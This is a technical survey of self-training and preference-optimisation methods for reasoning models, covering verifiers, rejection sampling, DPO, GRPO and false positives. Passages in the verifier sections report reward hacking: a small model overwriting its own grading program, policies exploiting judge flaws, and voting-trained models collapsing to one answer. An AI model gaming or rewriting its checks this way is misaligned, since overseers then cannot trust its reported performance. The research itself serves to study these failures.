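# Preference-optimisation methods for self-training language models on reasoning tasks

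## What self-training on reasoning problems means

Self-training improves a language model by training it on text it has generated. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). On reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, the text is a solution, made up of written working, known as a chain of thought, and a final answer. A program can usually check the answer, and the results determine which of the model's solutions training makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

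All the methods use the same loop. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce it to four steps: draw problems from a collection, have the model generate several solutions to each, have an outside source label the solutions good or bad, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the result. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Each pass is a round, and the source of the labels is the verifier, which may be a program that compares answers, a set of unit tests for code, a vote among the sampled solutions or another trained model. The methods differ mostly in the fine-tuning step.

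A model in self-training usually gets some outside help. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) allow verifiers and even teacher models in the training loop, as long as it runs without continuing human annotation. In most of the research, people supplied the problems and reference answers, and the model supplied the solutions. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model also writes the problems and judges its own data over repeated rounds.

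### Why train on a model's own solutions

Human-written worked solutions are expensive. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting them for every interesting kind of problem as infeasible, and *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) calls good human data a significant bottleneck, especially for hard problems that need experts. Answers alone are much easier to collect. MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, has 7,500 training problems, while Numina-Math, used for training in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), has about 860,000 with labelled answers. Given a problem and an answer to check against, a model can generate as many different solutions as the computing budget allows.

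Yang and colleagues add that, in the longer term, a model that is as good as the people who teach it may have little left to learn from their feedback. This supports self-training only where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Checking is easier for numerical answers, because comparing two numbers takes no longer for a hard problem than for an easy one.

### One problem, eight solutions

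In one arithmetic word problem, a school orders 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 23 pupils. How many pencils are left? The school starts with 168 pencils and gives away 115, so 53 remain.

Suppose a model samples 8 solutions, and two reach the correct answer, 53. Of the other six, two compute 14 × 12 as 158, one computes 23 × 5 as 105, two subtract 23 from 168, leaving out that each pupil gets five pencils, and one adds 115 to 168 instead of subtracting it. A verifier that checks only the final number marks 2 correct and 6 wrong. A problem whose samples include both successes and failures is called a mixed problem, and every method described below can learn from it.

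### How a model assigns a probability to a solution

At each point in a text the model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

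Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ the second and so on up to the last, $y_T$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If one of the correct pencil solutions is 60 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, the whole solution has probability $0.9^{60} \approx 0.0018$ and log-probability of about −6.3. At 1,000 tokens the log-probability would be about −105. Any single text is therefore improbable. The model can still solve the problem a quarter of the time because there are a great many ways to write a correct solution, and their probabilities add up.

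The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy, which here means the language model viewed as a probability distribution over solutions to a given problem. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a policy. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of example solutions, which is the sum above with its sign reversed, and so makes each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that the loss usually covers only the tokens of the response, not those of the problem. The procedure is the same whether a person or the model wrote the examples.

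Raising the probability of some texts must lower that of others, and the losers may include things worth keeping. Many methods therefore hold on to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model (often from the start of training), and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

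The divergence measures how much more probable solutions sampled from the current policy are, on average, under that policy than under the reference model. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on solutions that the reference model would rarely produce. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a multiple of this divergence.

Entropy, by contrast, measures how much variety remains in the policy's outputs. It is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples. Entropy is zero if the model always writes the same pencil solution, and log 8, about 2.1, if it chooses evenly among eight texts. Xiong and colleagues tracked both quantities during training. A policy with very little entropy keeps sampling the same working, so further rounds produce little that is new.

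The last distinction is between on-policy data, which are sampled from the current version of the model in training, and off-policy data, which come from an older version or a different model. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, "on-policy" in the reinforcement-learning literature means sampled from the exact current model, but people who work on preference tuning also use it for samples from the checkpoint at which that stage of training began. Under the strict definition, samples become off-policy after a single update. Xiong and colleagues drew solutions to 1,024 problems at a time and then updated in mini-batches of 512, so even their "online" methods were slightly off-policy for part of each iteration. They corrected for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

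### Pass rate, pass@k and the need for some success

The pass rate $p$ of a problem is the probability that one sampled solution passes the verifier. It equals the summed probability of all correct solutions, and the eight pencil samples put it at roughly 2/8, or 0.25. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes, which for a known pass rate is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows $p$, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that plugging an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Their alternative draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains a success:

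$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n=8$, $c=2$ and $k=4$ this comes to 0.79, whereas the naive formula gives 0.68.

A model can solve many more problems when it gets many attempts at each one instead of a single attempt. Codex, the 2021 programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. One problem had a pass rate of 0.005, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 samples. Self-training makes use of this gap, because it can turn solutions that the model rarely finds into ones it finds often.

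Researchers disagree about whether training adds new solutions or only makes a model's existing ones more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, allowing each model $k$ attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at $k=1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9% higher than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

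The self-training loop stops when the pass rate is zero. If all eight sampled solutions are wrong, there is no correct text to imitate, no solution to mark as chosen in a pair, and no difference in grade for a group method to use. Policy gradients are the standard method in reinforcement learning, and Davis and Recht write that "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint". Zelikman and colleagues met the problem early, when they could not get self-training started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more recent run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt at its task. Training is slow at low pass rates for the same reason. A batch of eight contains at least one success 90% of the time at $p=0.25$, but only 8% of the time at $p=0.01$.

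Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more sophisticated algorithms help when a model never solves its training problems. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never managed unaided. Four methods, including two that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts, all stayed at zero. All four worked on small graphs, where the model began at about 20% success. When half the training problems were instead graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones too, even with an ordinary algorithm. Some easier graphs didn't help. Mixing in graphs with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and stop, and graphs with very short branches taught it a simple look-up.

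The result comes from a small model on a toy task, but it confirms that some success is necessary. It also fits poorly with a strong reading of Yue and colleagues, because the trained model solved problems for which ordinary sampling had found no correct solutions before training.

### What each family makes of the eight samples

Davis and Recht point out that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on examples written by the model being trained. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of certain texts. The families of methods differ in which texts they use, what they compare those texts with, and how much weight they give each one.

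| Family | Training data from the pencil problem | Use of the 6 wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 2 texts to imitate | None |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on whole solutions | Up to 2 × 6 = 12 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected solution | As the rejected half of a pair |
| Step-level preferences | Pairs of next steps after a shared beginning: after "14 × 12 = 168", choose "23 × 5 = 115" over "168 − 23 = 145" | As a source of bad steps; their sound opening steps escape blame |
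| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | 8 weighted samples, 2 with positive and 6 with negative weight | Each becomes less likely |

The 12 pairs hold no more independent information than the 8 solutions they are built from, since each correct solution appears in six pairs and each wrong one in two. The step-level row has no fixed count because the number depends on how many solutions share a beginning and on whether the method samples new continuations from the point where they diverge.

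### From STaR to training at scale

In 2017, before language models of this kind existed, Expert Iteration alternated between using tree search to find good solutions and training a model to imitate them. STaR applied this loop to written reasoning in March 2022, sampling one solution per problem in each round. Methods from 2023 mostly sampled more solutions per problem. They include Yuan and colleagues' rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues' RAFT, Gulcehre and colleagues' ReST and, in December, Singh and colleagues' simplified ReST for larger models.

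DPO was published in 2023, and researchers began using it for self-training on reasoning problems in 2024, in two ways. V-STaR, which *RL-STaR* (2024) lists as a descendant of STaR, used it to train a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions. Pang and colleagues used it to train the policy itself. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), they also carried the model forward from round to round, whereas STaR restarted from the original model each time. Step-level variants of DPO also appeared in 2024. Companies were using DPO too. Meta's Llama 3 of July 2024 went through six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, according to the chronology in Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026).

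Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to training reasoning models. Some pipelines still used DPO. That of Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, applied it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists with GRPO, followed by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model samples its own text and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. Its successor that September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), used established algorithms and attributes essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more checkable training tasks.

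## Grading sampled solutions and choosing problems

Some verifiers need a known answer or a set of unit tests for every training problem. Voting and model-based grading work without either, but they make mistakes, and training tends to make the model produce more of the solutions they wrongly accept.

### Matching a known answer

An answer checker finds the final answer in the model's text, usually inside a marked box, tidies the notation and compares the result with the reference answer. A maths-aware checker parses both answers into expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it accepts 2/4 when the reference is 1/2, which a character-by-character comparison would reject.

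Common checkers differ widely on which answers they treat as equal. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their value and tested four checkers on them. The checkers each accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the default setting of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Another checker could not parse unreduced fractions such as 2/4. It also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerated errors of one part in ten thousand.

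Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so Xin's percentages are not error rates for training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on real model solutions to problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Rejections were more common for stronger models and harder problems. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in TinyV's audit were correct.

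When a grader wrongly rejects a correct solution, training that imitates only correct solutions loses a good example, and training that also uses incorrect solutions pushes the model away from it. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by using a small language model to recheck every rejected answer. This raised average accuracy after reinforcement learning from 55.0% to 57.3% and added 25.7% to the training time.

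Some problems are poorly suited to answer checking, no matter how good the checker is. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes training a medical model on multiple-choice questions, identifies this as a basic weakness of rewarding only the final answer. *Big-Math* (2025), a dataset for reinforcement learning, leaves out multiple-choice and true/false questions, though it includes 47,000 multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones. It also leaves out multi-part problems, which have several answers to match, and proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

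### Running unit tests

For code, the verifier runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Two programs that look nothing alike can both pass, so notation matters much less than in written answers. The usual error is accepting a wrong program because no test triggers its mistake. Gupta and Joshi survey a study in which researchers gave HumanEval, the 2021 problem set used with Codex, 80 times as many tests, which lowered measured pass@k by as much as 28.9%. In another, an automated attacker found known-wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

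Weak tests do limited harm if the model cannot learn to exploit them. In one surveyed study, they inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on other problems. However, when a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it, it learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true pass rate was 1.2%. Model-written tests can also be defective. In one study, 61.9% of model-written repair tests rejected the reference solution.

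### Counting votes

When a problem has no reference answer, the most common answer among the samples can be used instead. This assumes that a model's mistakes tend to differ while its correct solutions agree. The method suits the pencil problem poorly because its eight samples give 53, 43 and 145 twice each, and 63 and 283 once each, so the correct answer ties with two wrong ones.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, drop such problems by requiring the winning answer to have at least half the votes in the first round. For each remaining problem, they pair a solution that has the most popular answer with one that has the least popular, and train on the pairs with a version of DPO. Each pair's weight is the difference in votes between its two answers divided by the total number of votes. If six of eight samples give the most popular answer and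 one gives the least popular, the weight is 5/8. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The same kind of training with reference answers reached 64.3%. These results come from only two rounds of training on a 2024 model that had a good deal of room to improve.

Longer training has been less successful. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model a reward of 1 whenever its answer matched the majority of 32 samples. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with reference answers, but on a set of about 17,000 competition problems its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the maximum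 reward because all 32 samples agreed. Checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the drift. Let $m$ be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the KL penalty that holds it near its starting point. If the majority label stays fixed, the best policy under this reward has a new probability $m'$ that satisfies

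$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, whether or not it is correct. Repeated updates push $m$ towards 1. In the accompanying experiments, performance eventually fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that voting stayed stable for only one tested combination of model and subject, a mathematics-specialised model training on mathematics. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by voting reasoned correctly and then put "0" in the answer box to match the consensus.

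Voting works in the early stages, even when many of the votes are wrong, partly because a wrong label often leads to the right reward. If the majority answer to the pencil problem were 145, a solution ending in 63 would still correctly get a reward of 0, since 63 is also wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were.

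*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a second reason. Each update combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In tests on five models, the errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled across a large batch. The expected update had the same direction as one from reference answers, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels also preserved the direction, but flipping as many by a shared rule based on solution length destroyed it.

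Wilson and colleagues measured single updates, and their model trained with reference answers still performed better. Their account is compatible with the later collapses because errors stop cancelling once the model learns a habit that earns reward on every problem, such as always giving the same final answer.

### Using a model as the verifier

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, trained a verifier to recognise correct solutions, making use of the wrong solutions that STaR discards. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem and labelled them using known answers or unit tests. They trained the model that writes solutions on the correct ones, and used DPO to train a second model, the verifier, on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, so that it gave correct solutions a higher probability relative to a reference model. At test time, the first model wrote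 many candidates and the system submitted the one with the highest probability under the verifier. V-STaR improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods on Llama 2 models, which are now very old.

V-STaR's verifier only chose among finished solutions. Using a model's verdict as the training reward is riskier, because the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, which judged a fixed set of answers better than the untuned version did. But training with the fine-tuned verifier as the reward gave an average accuracy of 55.6%, against 57.3% with the untuned one, because the policy found patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted. Verifiers of this kind, which write out their reasoning before deciding, also accepted empty characters and garbled text. Verifiers that output only a verdict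 made fewer such errors. A policy can also exploit process reward models, which score individual steps.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier accepts a random fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong solutions and rejects a random fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones. For methods that compare each solution with the average of its group, the expected training signal shrinks by a factor of

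$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With error rates of 10% and 20%, $J$ is 0.7, and the model learns in the same direction but more slowly. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of problems reduced final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed at 30%. Errors that the policy can trigger are much worse. A model trained with an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean checker. With a language-model judge that favoured stock opening phrases, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

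The model can also judge its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models as judges of another model's solutions and found that they were right between 46% and 64% of the time. Training them to solve problems did little to improve their judging. The smallest gained 0.4 points, the middle one lost 4.6 and the largest gained 4.4. Training them only to judge their own solutions improved all three as judges, the smallest by nearly 17 points. It also left them about as good at solving problems as models trained directly for that, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. This training still relied on reference answers to determine which verdicts were right, so the result supports self-judging as a training exercise more than as a replacement for an outside verifier.

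### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A solution to the pencil problem might miscalculate 14 × 12 as 158 and 23 × 5 as 105, then subtract to get 53, the correct answer. A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept this solution, and training on it will make both mistakes more likely. A fair objection to self-training on final answers is that it teaches models to reach those answers without ensuring that their reasoning is sound.

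Such false positives are common enough to matter. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) manually checked a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers on the MATH benchmark and found faulty or incomplete reasoning in about 8% of them, and in 30% at the hardest level. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), which used a trained model to score the steps, found that the rate settled near 20% even as accuracy rose. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes typical faults, including skipped steps and unjustified assumptions. In one example, the model assumed three values of an unknown function and got the right answer from them.

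Models released in 2025 also produce false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates from 13.8% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. These rates overstate how often false positives occur on ordinary problems, because the 32 test questions were chosen for being ones where every correct answer from a weaker model had been a false positive.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that rewarding answers still favours sound reasoning on average. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's reasoning is sound, $a$ the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning and $b$ the probability of one after flawed reasoning. Their main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that $a > b$. The average reward is then $qa + (1-q)b$,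 and the two kinds of reasoning differ from it by

$$\text{sound: } (1-q)(a-b) > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } -q(a-b) < 0$$

GRPO weights each solution by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When groups are large and have mixed results, this raises the probability of sound reasoning and lowers that of flawed reasoning. With $q=0.3$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the rewards of sound solutions average 0.56 above the group average, and those of flawed solutions 0.24 below it.

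The theorem concerns averages, and the lucky pencil solution still gets the same positive weight as a sound one. The same assumption also helps methods that only imitate solutions with correct answers. With the numbers above, 30% of all samples are sound, compared with 79% of samples with correct answers. On a hard problem where $q$ is 0.02, the assumption still holds, but the second share falls to 16%, so most of the solutions that training imitates are flawed.

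To test their claim, Wen and colleagues defined CoT-pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. It uses the pass@k formula, but $c$ includes only solutions that meet both conditions. If one of the two correct pencil solutions had reached its answer through faulty reasoning, pass@4 would still be 0.79 but CoT-pass@4 would be 0.50.

They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the original caught up as $k$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every $k$ up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with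 correct reasoning rose from the start, but after 180 steps the model got nearly all the easy training problems right while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade the reasoning because there were too many solutions to check by hand. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases themselves. They required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so part of the gap may come from the trained model writing fuller explanations.

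The assumption can fail when a model has learned a false rule that happens to give the right answer, and Wen and colleagues accept that training may then reinforce the rule. Guessable questions weaken the effect by raising $b$, and false rejections by the answer checker weaken it by lowering $a$. The theorem is a good reason to expect answer-based training to improve reasoning on problems with hard-to-guess answers, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular problem.

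### Which problems give a contrast

Methods that compare correct with incorrect solutions learn only from mixed problems. If a problem has pass rate $p$ and the model samples $n$ solutions, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
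| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The table gives the chance that a problem's sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, leaving no contrast between them. This chance is the same at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but eight correct solutions can still be used for imitation, while eight wrong ones help only if the method can recover a correct solution from a failed one. Many problems can lack contrast. In Wilson and colleagues' first batch, only 164 of 256 problems had both correct and wrong solutions after 16 samples each.

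Problems of medium difficulty are the most efficient to train on, but which problems those are changes as the model improves. Problems it used to solve half the time become too easy to be useful, and it starts to solve some that it never solved before. Pass rates therefore need to be re-estimated during training.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.96 and 0.04, and a temperature of 1.2 to about 0.86 and 0.14. At low temperatures, the samples are near-copies of the model's most likely solution, while high temperatures add variety along with mistakes that the model would rarely make otherwise.

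Prasad and colleagues drew eight solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and, because later rounds produced few disagreements, eight more at 1.2 to find rejected solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues drew eight at 0.6. Settings like these come from experience with particular models, and there is no reason to expect one value to suit every model.

With a fixed sampling budget, drawing more samples per problem means covering fewer problems. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 needs ten samples on average for its first correct solution, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 needs a hundred, which could instead be spread over many easier problems. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* that, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, more than 28% of MATH training problems needed at least eight samples to produce a correct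 answer.

Two methods from autumn 2026 adjust the number of solutions sampled per problem during training. In one of them, *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the training program discards a solution if another solution to the same problem has the same reward and very similar wording. If it discards many in one pass through the data, it samples fewer per problem in the next. Together, discarding similar solutions and sampling fewer made training on visual geometry problems about twice as fast and raised average accuracy on other visual reasoning tests by about 1.6%.

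Moradi Kalarde and colleagues keep the total number of samples fixed and move samples between problems. Their method starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures on a problem, it estimates the pass rate as $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ and uses these estimates to choose which problem to sample next. Their preferred version maximises the lowest expected reward variance among the problems in the batch. In their example, four problems get 5, 2, 2 and 7 samples instead of 4 each. The method stops sampling the two problems of middling difficulty after one success and one failure, and gives the remaining samples to the easiest and hardest. It looks up each choice in a table computed before training, so choosing takes almost no time.

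With the same total number of attempts, this allocation beat uniform sampling in all 42 comparisons across four models, four datasets and three variants of GRPO. The gains ranged from 0.15 points to about 11, and were larger on datasets with more varied difficulty. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 48.6%, compared with 42.6% under uniform sampling. However, the reward depended only on the final answer, so extra attempts at a hard problem also give the model more chances to be rewarded for reaching the right answer by accident. The 2022 manual check found the most false positives on hard problems.

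## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: training on the correct solutions

Once a verifier has graded the samples, the simplest option is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which discards the wrong solutions and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones.

### One round, step by step

1. Sample several solutions to each training problem from the current model.
2. Grade them and discard the ones the verifier rejects.
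3. Remove near-duplicates, so that one way of solving a problem doesn't appear dozens of times.
4. Cap the number of solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't crowd out hard ones.
5. Fine-tune on what remains, and sample from the new model in the next round.

Some versions skip the third or fourth step. In the pencil problem, two of the eight solutions remain after grading. If both multiply 14 by 12, multiply 23 by 5, and then subtract, removing near-duplicates leaves one.

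The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the set $D$ of solutions that survive:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The cap matters because problems with higher pass rates contribute more correct solutions to the training set. With 32 samples per problem, a pass rate of 0.9 yields an average of about 29 correct solutions, and a pass rate of 0.05 yields 1.6. Without a cap, the easier problem has 18 times as much influence on the loss. A cap of ten solutions per problem reduces that to about six times.

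### The link to policy gradients

Suppose a correct solution earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is then the pass rate, and reinforcement learning tries to raise it by following its gradient. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

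Only correct solutions contribute to the last sum, and each contributes the same gradient as it would in supervised fine-tuning. For the pencil problem, both methods add the gradients of the same two solutions. The policy gradient divides the total by eight and fine-tuning divides it by two, but adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this difference.

Fine-tuning on correct samples matches a policy gradient exactly only for the first update, and only if training keeps every correct sample. After that update, the samples are off-policy. Removing duplicates or capping the number of samples per problem also breaks the match, because a policy gradient counts every correct sample. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out the connection in 2022 and noted that STaR departs from a policy gradient in two ways, by decoding greedily and by taking many gradient steps on the same batch.

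### The expectation-maximisation reading

Singh and colleagues justify the whole round, not just its first update, by treating it as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. The aim is to raise the logarithm of the pass rate, $\log p_\theta(x)$. For any distribution $q$ that covers only correct solutions,

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

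The expectation step picks the $q$ that makes the two sides equal for the current policy. That $q$ is the current policy restricted to correct solutions and rescaled to sum to 1. Sampling solutions from the current policy and discarding the wrong ones draws from exactly this distribution. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and adjusts the model to reduce the divergence, which is equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood of samples from $q$. If the divergence falls, the right-hand side rises above the old $\log p_\theta(x)$, so the pass rate must rise too.

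With unlimited samples and perfect fine-tuning, then, a round can't lower the average log pass rate on the training problems. The argument doesn't cover new problems, and real rounds use only a few dozen samples per problem. It also assumes that every solvable problem has the same total weight, whereas keeping all the correct samples gives easy problems more. Capping the number of solutions kept per problem brings the weights closer to equal. Equal weighting changes what training maximises, which also matters for GRPO. If a problem's pass rate is zero, no suitable $q$ exists.

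EM also explains the method's practical appeal. The sampling policy stays fixed for a whole round, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from a changing policy. Sampling and training can therefore run separately, which is easier with large models.

### Four versions

| Version | Samples per problem | Solutions kept | Model that fine-tuning starts from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
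| STaR (2022) | 1, plus 1 with a hint if the first fails | Correct ones | Original | Until accuracy levels off |
| RFT (2023) | 100 | One for each distinct list of equations | Original | 1 |
| ReST-EM (2023) | 32 or 64 | Up to 10 correct ones | Original | A few |
| RAFT (2023) | 8 to 32 in the first experiments | The one with the highest reward | Current | About 10 to 18 |

The original results come from models that are now very weak, but the designs still matter, because later methods reuse the parts.

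### Hints from the known answer

STaR samples one solution per problem greedily, always choosing the model's most probable next token. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new solution reaches that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint. Zelikman and colleagues added hints because a loop that trains only on successes stops improving once the model solves no new training problems. They restarted fine-tuning from the original model in each round to avoid overfitting.

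The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5% accuracy with hints and 68.8% without. When fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, it reached 60.0%. Hints raised the share of training problems used from 70% to 87%. They helped much less on GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without, because hinted solutions covered only another 0.5% of the problems.

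A model that has seen the answer may write a justification that leads to it without supporting it. Some of GPT-J's solutions only stated that the answer must have a certain property and asserted that the chosen option had it. Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary experiments and saw a substantial increase in correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so ReST-EM doesn't use hints.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing hints with extra sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. This produced more correct answers from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained with neither hints nor extra sampling. Yet RFT and ReST-EM both sample at 0.7 and improve their models. The most likely explanation is that Zelikman and colleagues' model, GPT-J, was too weak to produce much sound reasoning at that temperature.

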